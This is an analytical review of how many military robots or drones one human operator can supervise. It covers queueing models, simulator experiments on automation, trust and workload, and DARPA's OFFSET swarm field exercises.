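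Their survey also rearranges the formula as IT = NT/(FO − 1), which can be used to find such hidden demands on the operator's time. If robots with a neglect time of 300 seconds should take 30 seconds each, but an operator can manage only six of them, each one actually takes 300/5 = 60 seconds, including 30 seconds that the designer did not count.

### How queues grow

An operator who is constantly busy has no time to spare when two robots need attention at once. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. The 10.6 drones in Xu and colleagues' calculation would keep the operator busy 100% of the time, so a 70% limit would allow seven.

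Queueing theory explains why waits become long well before the operator is busy 100% of the time. If calls for help arrive at random and vary randomly in length, a textbook result gives the average wait as IT × u/(1 − u), where IT is the interaction time and u is the share of time that the operator is busy. With an interaction time of 30 seconds, the average wait is 30 seconds when the operator is busy 50% of the time, 70 seconds at 70%, four and a half minutes at 90%, and nine and a half minutes at 95%.

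That result assumes an endless supply of new calls. In a fixed group, robots already in the queue do not call again, so the queue can never be longer than the group. Engineers have a model for this, originally meant for a mechanic who looks after several machines. For N robots it uses a number S, built up one robot at a time from S₀ = 1:

S_N = 1 + N × (IT/NT) × S_(N−1)

The operator is busy for a fraction 1 − 1/S_N of the time, and the average wait is N × IT / (1 − 1/S_N) − NT − IT. The table shows the results for the example, where NT is 300 seconds and IT is 30 seconds in quiet conditions, and both are 60 seconds under jamming.

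| Robots | Operator busy, quiet | Average wait, quiet | Operator busy, jammed | Average wait, jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 3 seconds | 80% | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 44% | 14 seconds | Over 99% | 3 minutes |
| 8 | 66% | 33 seconds | Over 99% | 6 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 64 seconds | Over 99% | 9 minutes |
| 20 | Over 99% | 4.5 minutes | Over 99% | 18 minutes |

The basic formula gives a maximum of eleven robots per operator, but when that many robots need help at random times, each waits about a minute per request, even on a quiet day. Eight is the most robots an operator can direct while staying busy less than 70% of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators supervising robots together and also found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

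The table probably understates the waits, because in the model the operator notices every call at once. The table also shows that a ratio that leaves the operator spare time in peacetime can leave him none in war. With five robots, he is idle more than half the time in quiet conditions, and a unit trying to save manpower would be tempted to give him more. Under jamming, the same five keep him fully occupied, and each robot waits three minutes at a time.

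### One order for all, or one for each

So far, each robot has needed its own orders. Command complexity is how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots, which depends on how he gives orders. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) distinguish three patterns in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, an account of a swarm system built by the arms maker Northrop Grumman.

If the robots work independently and each needs its own order, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, written O(n). At 10 seconds per order, giving orders to 100 robots takes nearly 17 minutes. By then, the situation the operator had in mind at the start may have changed.

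If the operator has to coordinate the robots with one another, the effort grows faster than the number of robots, written O(>n). Taranta and colleagues borrow the example of two vehicles pushing the corners of a box. The operator has to switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight, so neither can be neglected while the operator attends to the other. If every pair in a group of 100 robots needed coordinating, there would be 4,950 pairs, which would take almost 14 hours at 10 seconds each.

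If one order serves the whole group, the operator's effort is O(1), meaning it stays about the same however many robots there are. In the Northrop Grumman system, an operator can order an "overhead scan" of an area, and software divides the area into regions and sends drones to cover them. The company's ratio of more than 150 robots to one operator depends on orders of this kind.

A very high ratio of robots to people does not by itself prove that the robots are making decisions. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) describes an online game in which players used the arrow keys to steer up to 500 simulated robots. The robots had no autonomy, and every one received exactly the same push. Robots that can only all move in the same direction are of little use in a battle, where one has to go round a building while another watches the door. For one order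 to produce different actions from different robots, software has to work out which robot does what.

Group orders also have limits. Hussein and colleagues explain that a swarm needs time to settle after one order before it is ready for another, so an anxious operator who keeps correcting it can make it perform worse. Faults also tend to affect particular robots, so the work of dealing with them grows with the number of robots, even though one person can give the orders for 150. In the Northrop Grumman team, a "swarm health engineer" does part of this work, diagnosing individual machines while the operator directs the whole swarm.

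Management theory had a version of this problem long before there were drones. In 1933 the consultant V. A. Graicunas published a formula for the number of relationships that a manager with n subordinates might have to deal with:

n × (2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

Graicunas counted the manager's relationship with each subordinate, the relationships between subordinates, and the manager's dealings with each possible group. With five subordinates, there are 5, 20 and 75 of these, for a total of 100. With six, the total is 222.

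| Robots or subordinates | One order for the group | One order each | Pairs to coordinate | Graicunas's relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 45 | 5,210 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 190 | 10,486,140 |

Graicunas counted possible relationships, not hours of work, and most of the ten million relationships among twenty subordinates will never matter. Fan-out measures time but ignores relationships between robots, so by that measure a sixth robot adds only a fifth to the load of the first five. The actual load of directing a group of robots lies somewhere between what the two models imply, and depends on how many of the relationships the software handles.

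Software can handle the relationships between robots well when the robots share maps and avoid each other, and the operator then never sees those relationships. When that software fails, he has to handle them himself. For example, if two drones lose contact with each other and both head for the same landing spot, he has a problem that neither drone would have caused alone.

### When every robot calls at once

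A hundred robots running the same software can all fail in the same way at the same moment. If one operator needs 30 seconds to help each robot, the last robot waits 99 × 30 = 2,970 seconds, or nearly 50 minutes, and the average wait is about 25 minutes. Small drones with 40 minutes of battery left would run out of power before the operator reached them if they were near the end of the queue.

The operator's average workload does not show this danger. Suppose each of the hundred robots needs 30 seconds of help in 1% of minutes. The operator then gets one call a minute on average and is busy half the time. If the robots fail independently, the average wait is about half a minute and he can cope comfortably. Now suppose the faults have a common cause, so that all hundred robots call together in 1% of minutes and none call in the rest. His average workload is the same, but about once every 100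 minutes he faces a 50-minute queue.

A jammer can have the same effect on robots whose software is working properly. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, a drone on autopilot halts when its GPS signal gets bad enough, and the operator has to step in. If all 15 drones in their largest fleet lost GPS together and the operator spent 38 seconds on each, the last would wait almost nine minutes, longer than the entire seven-minute inspection mission.

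More operators would shorten the wait but lower the number of robots per person. With ten operators instead of one, the last of the hundred robots waits four and a half minutes, and there are ten robots per person. A force could also keep spare operators for emergencies, but an accurate ratio has to include them.

Fixing all the robots with one order takes less of the operator's time. If they all have the same fault in the same circumstances, such as a wrong setting, the operator can diagnose one robot in 30 seconds and send the correction to the rest. This is an advantage of shared software. It doesn't work if the link is down, or if a hundred robots have stopped in different places and need different ways out. And if the operator's diagnosis is wrong, the wrong correction goes to every robot.

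### Assumptions that fail in combat

Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assume that the robots are all of one kind and that they perform independent tasks. Cummings and Mitchell make the same two assumptions, but neither holds for long in a battle.

Mixed groups are the easier problem, because Olsen and Goodrich's attention shares can be added up. A bomber with neglect and interaction times of 60 seconds each uses half of an operator's time, and a scout with times of 300 and 30 seconds uses one eleventh. The operator can direct the bomber and five scouts, which take 95% of his time, but a sixth scout would raise the total to 105%. Robots that were identical at launch may also come to need different amounts of help, for example if one loses a camera and another has half its battery left.

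The failure of the independence assumption matters more, because it makes the formulas too optimistic in the conditions that concern Hepworth and colleagues. Enemy action gives many robots the same problem at once. Combined attacks also require robots to time their actions to one another, so a robot that has to strike while another distracts the defenders cannot wait for the operator to finish with other robots.

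The formulas also assume that an operator spends the same time on every robot throughout. In Olsen and Wood's experiments, some paid students did not try hard even in a quiet room, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes, and measured fan-out rose considerably. Their simulated robots also never crashed, and they acknowledged that people would trust real robots less and so leave them alone for shorter periods.

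A soldier under fire is highly motivated but may be exhausted, frightened or wounded. If stress doubles the time he needs for each robot from 30 seconds to 60, his fan-out drops from eleven to six, even though the robots and the link are unchanged. If he has to take cover for six minutes, all eleven robots exceed their neglect time before he returns to any of them.

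## Laboratory experiments with operators of many robots

To find out whether a person with ten robots will notice the one that is failing, researchers put people in front of simulators and add robots until something goes wrong, because the answer can't be calculated from neglect times. In most of these experiments, problems begin somewhere between four and ten robots if each robot may need separate attention. Researchers disagree more about how much the operator should leave to the software.

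### The plateau at eight robots

In a 2004 paper, Olsen and Wood gave each player 18 simulated robots and counted how many were moving at any moment. The averages ranged from 0.89 to 9.09. Becker and colleagues credit Olsen and Wood with finding that extra robots add little beyond about eight, but the paper doesn't report that result. It does contain a sketch of a curve that rises and then flattens, which illustrates a method that Olsen and Wood decided not to use because it needed too many test runs.

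The number of robots a player could keep going depended on the robots' autonomy and speed, and on the density of obstacles in the maze. With robots that could plan a route, players kept about five going when the obstacle density was 35%, and nine when it was 22%. With robots that simply stopped at obstacles, the easier maze raised the average only from 1.5 to 1.8. When these simpler robots moved three times as fast, the average dropped from 2.5 to 0.9, so players could not keep even one going all the time. A force that works out its ratio of robots to operators on open ground may find it far too high in a ruined town.

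### How capacity grows with automation

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews several earlier simulator studies to find the largest number of vehicles that one operator handled well in each. It divides the work into keeping the vehicle stable, navigating, and managing the mission, which includes sensors and targets. Software kept the vehicle stable in every study.

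The studies differed in how they divided decisions between the operator and the automation. Under management by consent, the operator is "in the loop" and must approve each action. Management by exception puts the operator "on the loop", where the system acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time.

| What the operator supervised | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
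|---|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance aircraft | By hand | By hand | 1 |
| The same, with navigation help | Consent | By hand | 2 |
| The same, with automatic alerts | By hand | Consent | 2 |
| Uncrewed aircraft, in studies of 2002 and 2004 | Consent or veto | Consent | 4 |
| Armed aircraft | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Armed aircraft attacking air defences | Consent | A choice of options, or consent | 5 |
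| Munitions that search for targets | Fully automatic | Consent or veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles in flight | Fully automatic | Consent | 12 |

Capacity clearly rises with automation, but the vehicles and tasks also differ from row to row. The two highest figures are for fast weapons that do not return, so the operator has little to do except name a target. The figure of 8 also comes from a demonstration in which the munitions were supposed to find targets and divide them among themselves without help, which no weapon in service at the time could do.

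The figure of twelve comes from an experiment, published by Cummings and Guerlain in 2007, that tested operators with 8, 12 and 16 missiles. According to Cummings's description of the simulator, the operator watched missiles and targets on a map and redirected missiles in flight as the battle changed. Supervising twelve missiles that need an occasional new target is much less work than supervising twelve drones that each send back video.

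Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that they assigned the levels of automation themselves, retrospectively, and that most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. They also describe a model that penalized fuel use, missed targets and delays. With those penalties included, the best number of armed aircraft per operator was between two and four, and performance dropped markedly beyond about five. An operator may therefore be able to cope with more robots than a commander should give him.

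Even a small increase in the number of robots can make operators perform worse. In 2004, Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre had 24 people at the US Air Force Academy monitor three and five simulated aircraft, and found that they did significantly worse with five.

Greater autonomy can make results worse. *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, a paper on urban search and rescue, cites experiments with two to four robots in which greater autonomy reduced the operators' workload but also their performance, because the software did the jobs less well than people. The paper predicts that greater autonomy will improve performance in larger teams. That is plausible, since an operator who has time to do the difficult parts himself with three robots would not have time with fifteen.

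### Five, ten and fifteen drones

In 2026, Xu and colleagues tested their headset display on six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed. Each pilot supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones that inspected five buildings in a city centre, and the order of fleet sizes varied. GPS failures, which forced the pilot to fly a drone by hand, happened more often in the larger fleets.

Three times in each mission, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilot how many drones had stopped, why, and how many more would probably stop in the next minute. The answers measured situation awareness, meaning whether the pilot has seen what is happening, understands it and can predict what will happen next.

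| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, as rated by the pilot (maximum 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The last row is the row above it multiplied by the number of drones. With ten drones instead of five, pilots got nearly twice as much done but knew much less about the state of their drones. A commander who judged them by output alone would have thought that they managed ten drones almost as well as five.

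Output per drone fell with fifteen drones, perhaps because some had little left to inspect towards the end rather than because of the pilots. The largest fleet covered about 90% of the buildings' 532 inspection points. Olsen and Wood had seen the same problem in their maze experiments and called it task saturation. With only six pilots, the small differences between ten and fifteen drones could also be due to chance.

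The interviews are more directly relevant to Hepworth and colleagues' claim. With five drones, pilots often stepped in to improve the plan, for instance by sending a drone to finish a small building first. With fifteen, they mostly left the drones alone. One pilot found that such a large fleet needed too much attention and it was easier to "just let it go". Another put all his effort into keeping the drones safe and had none left for strategy.

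The drones ran the same software in every fleet, and the pilots had the same authority over them. So the drones' granted degrees of freedom stayed the same while their effective degrees of freedom grew with the size of the fleet. This experiment comes closest to a direct laboratory test of the claim. The result supports the claim, but the evidence is what a few pilots said afterwards.

One pilot with no licence set the waypoints for the fifteen drones himself before take-off, because he expected trouble if he left this to the software. He kept more control over the routes by making his decisions earlier, when he had time. This works as long as the situation doesn't change after take-off.

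### Too few robots

An operator can also have too little to do. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) describes an experiment in which 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles in suburbs modelled on Coventry, England. They did best with five to seven vehicles and could handle a temporary surge to nine. People with only three tended to micromanage. They often thought a vehicle needed manual control when it didn't, and handed it over.

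Earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise ranged from two to twelve. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to experiments that mixed watching the vehicles with intervening in them. In Coventry's simulated streets, participants only watched, and a separate remote operator took over any vehicle with a problem. A person doing both jobs would presumably manage fewer than five to seven vehicles. An army that copied this arrangement would also have to count the second operator in its ratio of operators to vehicles.

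### Consent or veto

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception for operators controlling up to four simulated aircraft. According to a review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, in this study and a 2004 follow-up, management by consent was associated with the best scores, the best situation awareness and the most trust.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite later experiments in which operators controlling several aircraft on tight schedules did better under management by exception, where the system acts unless the operator vetoes it. Under management by consent, performance could fall sharply as the workload rose, because every decision had to wait for the operator.

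Barnes, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments*, describe another experiment in which operators who could veto the software's choices did better than operators who had to consent to each one. Pedestrians crossed a simulated robot's path, and the software chose a response under rules of engagement that the researchers had written. Its choices were right either 60% or 90% of the time. Operators with a veto also did better than the software alone. They caught some of its mistakes when it was unreliable and mostly let it work when it was reliable.

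The results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the software makes 100 proposals, 90 of them right, and the operator has time to check 40. Under the veto, the other 60 go ahead unchecked, and on average six of them are wrong. Under consent, the 60 wait unless he approves them unread, which lets the same six mistakes through. If the software is right only 60% of the time, the 60 contain 24 mistakes on average. Consent is better than the veto when a wrong action does more harm than a late one, and worse when it does less. An operator with time to check all 100 proposals can catch the mistakes under either system.

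So a veto saves the operator time mainly by letting him skip checking. This is acceptable for a change of route, but a veto over an attack means little if the operator has not looked at the target. Nor does a veto solve the problem of attention, since Cummings and Mitchell's operators overlooked things even with the veto software.

The best division of work between people and software also depends on the task. In another experiment that Barnes and colleagues review, people guided robots through a 1/35-scale model of an Iraqi city. People working by hand spotted a possible hazard and stopped the robot 37% of the time, compared with 67% for the software. A person and software together did better than either alone at identifying the object and deciding what to do about it, except when the operator was very busy. Armed forces raise the robot-to-human ratio to keep operators busy, so the results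 for very busy operators may matter more to them.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

Over-trust means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies, for instance by approving its proposals without checking them. Under-trust means ignoring or overruling it when it is right. Both become more likely when operators lose situation awareness, because they no longer know enough to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

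Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite a 2006 test as a clear case of operators trusting automation too much. R. D. Dunlap tested a system in which one operator directed four, six or eight armed aircraft and could accept, reject or replace the plans the software proposed. The proposals were usually right, and operators got used to accepting them. At higher levels of automation, operators destroyed more objects that were not targets. Dunlap's final design limited each operator to four aircraft.

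The mistakes occurred under management by consent, in which the system acts only after a person approves, so requiring approval was not enough to prevent them. A person can be "in the loop" for every attack and still contribute very little to the decision.

Hussein and colleagues report that people are less likely to notice a failure when the automation has been consistently reliable, and that heavy workload and fatigue add to this complacency. The supervisor of a swarm that performs perfectly for a month may therefore be less alert than the supervisor of one that makes a small mistake every day.

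Trusting the software too little can do just as much harm. In the pedestrian experiment, operators under consent tended to wrongly second-guess the software when it was reliable. Suppose an operator would be right 75% of the time on his own, and he overrules the software whenever he disagrees. The final decision is then always his own, so he is right 75% of the time however reliable the software is. That is an improvement if the software is right 60% of the time, but it makes the results worse if the software is right 90% of the time. To help in both cases, he has to know how reliable the software is, and in war that can change from one hour to the next.

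Researchers can learn little about how well operators will use a system by asking how much they trust it. In the pedestrian experiment, operators reported more trust in consent than in full autonomy but performed worse with consent.

Ruff and colleagues found that when the automation became less reliable, trust declined as the number of aircraft rose. Dixon and Wickens, also cited in the 2007 review, found that performance dropped under heavy workload even when the automation was perfectly reliable.

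The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Barnes and colleagues describe three experiments with RoboLeader, a software assistant that monitored a group of robots and proposed solutions for the operator to approve. In the first, operators with RoboLeader rerouted up to eight robots around unexpected obstacles faster than operators working by hand.

The second experiment compared a version of the assistant that raised false alarms with one that missed problems. Earlier research had suggested that false alarms were worse because people stop believing them, but here operators searched for targets better with the version that raised false alarms. They could dismiss a false alarm with a glance at the map. Operators whose assistant missed problems had to keep checking the map, which gave them a better idea of where the robots were but took their eyes off the targets. With many more robots,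 checking false alarms would take more time, and they might well be worse than missed problems, as the earlier research had suggested.

### Whether it helps to show more

The third RoboLeader experiment gives little evidence that operators will trust software about the right amount if they can see what it is doing and why, as designers often hope. Operators used four robots to trap a moving vehicle, and some saw a display of how far the robots' progress differed from the best solution. The display made little difference, and Barnes and colleagues suggest that the ordinary map already showed enough. The experiment is a weak test, though, because the display showed how well the plan was going, not why the software had chosen it.

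In the same experiment, the fully automatic version found the right solution 86% of the time. When the operator chose the end points and RoboLeader worked out the rest, the success rate was 96%. The difference was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that sharing the decision was better.

The pilots in Xu and colleagues' experiment had mixed opinions of the much richer display. Several said the planned waypoints helped them see where the drones were going. One pilot confused the waypoints with the points from the drones' scans and became unsure what the drones were doing. Another turned the scans off to reduce clutter.

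People controlling very large groups of robots can perform better when they see less detail. In one version of Becker and colleagues' online game, some players saw every robot, while others saw only the group's average position and spread. The players who saw less finished faster, which surprised the researchers. Early testers suggested that following 100 robots at once was overwhelming.

Those robots could only all move the same way, so the players did not need to know each robot's position. In a real swarm, an average can hide a robot that is about to fly into a hill. A display that shows the whole group and marks only the exceptions avoids this if the software can recognise them, but the operator then depends, again, on the software to flag the cases it cannot be trusted to handle.

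### When the number of robots changes

Most experiments keep the number of robots fixed during a task. In war the number changes as drones crash, run out of power or arrive from another unit. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies, with 16 and 18 participants, that tested how people react to such changes.

Each participant watched a seven-second video of drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished, and at the end the participant reported its colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7. The next video had either the same number of drones or a different number. The first study used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by two at a time. The second used 8 to 24 and changed it by 4 to 16.

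After a small cut in the number of drones, people tended to rate their workload higher than when the number had been the same all along. Hunt and colleagues call this "workload residue". Somebody who goes from 12 drones to 10 still feels some of the strain of 12. After a small increase, people rated their workload the same or lower, as if they had eased into the larger number. Neither change had much effect on accuracy.

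Larger changes gave a different result. Accuracy was lower than without a change when the number rose by eight, and higher when it fell by eight. The differences in reported workload disappeared. Hunt and colleagues attribute this to a mental reset caused by the shock, and several participants described large increases as stressful or said they had panicked.

The reset is a doubtful explanation. Hunt and colleagues first predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, but the ratings moved closer to it. They still count the prediction as supported, arguing that a large enough shock cancels the smaller effects. A simpler explanation is that people can hardly tell 10 drones from 12 in a seven-second video, so they repeat something close to their last rating. That would keep ratings high after a small cut and low after a small increase, but not after a change too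 large to miss. The fall in accuracy after large increases is harder to dismiss, because accuracy is not self-rated.

Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones to a swarm gradually, which is sensible when a commander has the choice. They also suggest using larger changes to clear the leftover workload, but this makes sense only for cuts, since large increases made people less accurate. Operators can't choose the size of the change when an enemy shoots down part of the swarm.

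The participants only had to spot a vanished drone, which Hunt and colleagues acknowledge software can often do by itself. The participants never gave an order, chose a target or worked out why the drone had gone. An operator who loses two drones in combat has to do all of that and reassign the drones' tasks, so his workload might stay high because of duties that these studies left out.

### What a simulator leaves out

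Few of these experiments lasted long enough for participants to get very tired. Hunt and colleagues' videos lasted seven seconds each, Xu and colleagues' missions lasted seven minutes, and nobody in Olsen and Wood's early tests worked for more than two hours. Short experiments probably also understate over-trust, because complacency takes time to develop, and people who have just started using a system and know that researchers are watching have had little chance to stop checking it.

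The experiments also had no enemy trying to defeat the participants. Xu and colleagues added GPS failures and a time limit, but when a drone lost GPS, the radio link still worked and the pilot could fly it by camera. An enemy might wait until the pilot was busy with another drone, then jam both GPS and the radio link. Experiments that set the software's reliability at 60% or 90% have a similar weakness, because software that is right 90% of the time against ordinary scenery may be wrong nearly every time against an enemy who has learned what fools it.

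Danger and lasting consequences are the hardest conditions to add to a laboratory experiment. Xu and colleagues' pilots worked in a quiet meeting room, and a crash had no consequences for them. One pilot said that in reality five drones would be comfortable, ten would be pushing it, and fifteen is something "I only do in a simulator". An operator who may kill a civilian might check each target more carefully and so manage fewer robots, while one under fire might approve any action that seems likely to end the attack.

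Some of the experiments' limitations make operators look worse than trained crews would. Hunt and colleagues recruited members of the public online and trained them with a five-minute video and a short practice, whereas a drone crew may work together for months. Barnes and colleagues also found that people with better spatial ability and more gaming experience did better, and an army can select for both. Researchers could jam the link in a simulator or keep a crew awake for two nights before testing it, but they cannot ethically expose the crew to enemy fire.

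## Field exercises and demonstrations

Small teams working outdoors have directed far more robots than the four to ten at which most simulator operators begin to have trouble. They managed this by giving orders to groups of robots and leaving the details to software. The largest exercises also exposed operators to cold, wind, long days and radio failures, which the laboratory studies left out, although the operators were not under fire.

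### Fifty aircraft, and aircraft out of contact

At the US Naval Postgraduate School, a university for military officers, a team of two people controlled 50 small aircraft in flight at once, or 25 per person. According to Taranta and colleagues, this work, published in 2016, was effectively the direct predecessor of the bigger exercises that followed.

The fixed-wing aircraft could not take off vertically, which limited how many could launch at once. If one takes off every 30 seconds, the first has been flying for nearly 25 minutes when the fiftieth leaves, so a big swarm can use up a good part of its endurance while assembling. The flight involved real launches, weather and radio links, but no opponent. A later experiment set two of these swarms against each other in a mock battle for control of the air.

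In trials of its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme, the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had aircraft work together without communications or satellite navigation, following aims that a commander had set beforehand. The successes are DARPA's own claims, and a planned outage on a test range is easier to handle than one that an enemy times to do the most damage.

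### How one order becomes many robot actions

DARPA's OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) held six field exercises between 2018 and 2021. Two contractor teams each built a swarm of air and ground robots to work in a town, with a target of about 250 robots. Northrop Grumman led one team, and Raytheon BBN led the other, which included Oregon State University and the software company SIFT.

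Both teams divided the work into three layers. A tactic is an order for a group, such as scanning an area from above. A primitive is an action by one robot, such as moving to a point. Algorithms carry out the primitive by locating the robot, planning a path and driving the motors.

For one of Northrop Grumman's overhead scans, the operator chooses what to look at by drawing a shape on a map. Software then offers each part of the shape to the robots as a job, and every robot sends back a bid based on its distance from the job, its remaining battery and the condition of its parts. A central program compares the bids and assigns the jobs, and each chosen robot plans its own route.

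One primitive can also override another. Taranta and colleagues give the example of a robot that is moving to a point when it recognises a danger it cannot escape, so it abandons the move and engages the threat. The robot attacks even though the operator ordered only a movement. This counts as granted freedom because the software permits it, but a commander who looked only at the tactic's name would not know that he had granted it.

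The team preferred central assignment because it made clear which robots would take which jobs and put less traffic on the radio network. However, the operator could not command a robot that the central program could not reach. In an earlier exercise, the company Heron Systems had demonstrated robots that shared out jobs among themselves, so a robot that had lost contact with the operator could still take on a job through a neighbour. Northrop Grumman's team plans to move in that direction by running the central program on the robots themselves. This makes the swarm harder to paralyse, but it also lets robots start new work when the operator cannot see or stop them.

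The Raytheon team's operator, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a model of the town. The team wrote a mission plan in advance. The commander triggered each stage with a signal and added tactics as information came in, either naming particular robots for a tactic or letting the software choose them. One commander said that triggering the plan caused a lot of anxiety but involved little work, and that there was no real way to change the plan's structure once it was running. The team had therefore exercised much of its control over the robots before launch, by writing the plan.

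### 174 vehicles and one operator

The last exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The town had about 45 buildings in an area some 300 metres across. In the scenario, an enemy was developing a weaponised disease there, and the swarm had to scout the town, isolate its targets, raid the buildings and hold the ground.

Northrop Grumman's team brought 274 vehicles: 158 quadcopters, 97 ground robots and 19 fixed-wing aircraft that could take off vertically. By the end of the event, one operator was using 174 of them at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, with more on standby.

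The figure of 174 is a peak. Taranta and colleagues report collisions, sensor faults and repairs on site, but not how many vehicles kept working throughout a run. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), the Raytheon team's account of the same exercise, says that Northrop Grumman had 91 aircraft and 90 ground robots ready when the two teams shared the town on the last day. If both accounts describe the same run, seven aircraft were never used. The aircraft also could not all have stayed up for a whole 3.5-hour run, because the Raytheon team's drones, some of which were the same model, flew for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery.

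The vehicles mostly did reconnaissance. The ground robots could not locate themselves precisely enough to get through doorways, so the team took little part in the later stages of the mission. In one run, the operator started the swarm with nine tactics and 14 shapes and points drawn on the map. Three fixed-wing aircraft left first, quadcopters followed a minute later to scan three areas, and ground robots set off a minute after that. The operator also had to draw no-go zones by hand around trees missing from the digital map. In a run with 100 robots, the swarm made about 600 detections in the first 20 minutes.

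When hardware failed or the automation was not good enough, the operator could not create new work for the swarm, and robots sat idle. So a high ratio of robots to people can leave robots with nothing to do, as one objection to Hepworth and colleagues' claim would predict. Taranta and colleagues attribute these difficulties to the nature of the experiment and say they do not reflect normal operations. That is hard to accept, because they also say most task failures occurred because robots could not locate themselves and navigate, and a real battle would make both harder.

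Another 12 or 13 people supported the one operator. They were the swarm health engineer, a commander who decided what the swarm should do next, a field operations officer who ran the launch area with eight or nine support staff, and a network engineer who helped with the radios.

| People counted | Number | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1 | 174 |
| Operator, commander and health engineer | 3 | 58 |
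| Everyone | 13 or 14 | 12 or 13 |

The middle row is probably the fairest count of the staff who directed the robots, because the commander made decisions and the health engineer dealt with individual robots. Some of the other staff were there for safety, and an army might do without them, but it would still need people to repair robots and change batteries. Another company, Sentien Robotics, demonstrated a trailer that stored, charged and launched drones automatically, but with only two launch pads it could not launch a large swarm quickly.

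### How often the commanders were overloaded

Adams and colleagues measured the workload of the Raytheon team's two swarm commanders, who mostly took turns. Both had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017, so they were about as well prepared as anyone could be.

Each commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate the commander's mental, physical, listening and speaking effort. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker to the headset, so for visual effort they used an average value from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. They combined the five values into a score out of 100 and counted 60 or more as overload.

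The system produced 12,181 usable estimates over twelve shifts, and 377 of them (3.1%) indicated overload. The paper gives 3.2%, apparently from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. At five seconds per estimate, the commanders were overloaded for about 31 minutes in 17 hours.

The abstract nevertheless says, of the same data and measure, that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, but the longest burst lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says that the estimates crossed the threshold frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time".

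The average also hides how unevenly the overload was spread.

| Period | What was happening | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November | A long shift with no visitors | 0.5% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | Important visitors watching a mass launch | 16% |
| 16 November, after they left | Normal operations, with virtual robots added | 4.7% |
| 17 November, midday | Strong wind and repeated network failures | 6% |
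| 18 November, afternoon | Two commanders sharing the swarm | 0%, with only one of them measured |

During the mass launch, the commander was overloaded about one minute in six, so a force that chose its ratio of robots to people from the 3% average would underestimate the workload in busy periods.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Stress raises the heart rate, so the software counted some of the commanders' stress as physical effort, which raised the estimates. The fixed value for visual effort probably lowered them at the busiest moments, when a commander was trying to keep track of dozens of robots in the headset. The noise meter also kept failing, so the researchers filled the gaps with random values near its average reading.

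The commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, compared with the software's average estimate of 47. At 10:43 on 16 November, the software estimated the commander's workload at 61, just into overload, while he rated it at 39. The software may have been wrong, or he may have been too absorbed to notice how busy he was. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether his decisions got worse.

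### Which missions succeeded

Adams and colleagues write that the commander "was able to successfully complete the missions", but the three shifts they describe in detail only partly support this.

The goal of the 16 November shift was to get every working vehicle into the launch area and keep as many as possible moving while the visitors watched, and by that standard it went well. The commander had 91 real vehicles and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. After the visitors left, the team added 30 virtual robots, which looked almost the same on the commander's display, and the commander sent out 103 different vehicles. The shift therefore reached 100 robots only by including virtual ones and counting vehicles that were not necessarily all active at once. Virtual robots take as much effort to give orders to as real ones, but they don't crash or get in each other's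 way.

The next day went much worse. Network failures kept almost all the real vehicles on the ground for the first hour and a half, while the team repeatedly restarted its systems and practised with virtual vehicles. When the commander launched the real swarm at 13:31, the headset was not showing where the vehicles were. Almost immediately, quadcopters of one older model began to fall out of the sky, probably because of the wind. Restoring the display took about four minutes, and another two passed before the commander started ordering that model home. For those six minutes, the commander had authority over every robot but no practical way to use it, so the robots in effect had far more freedom than anyone had intended. The commander spent the rest of the shift trying to get ground robots to a building, but they did not respond as expected.

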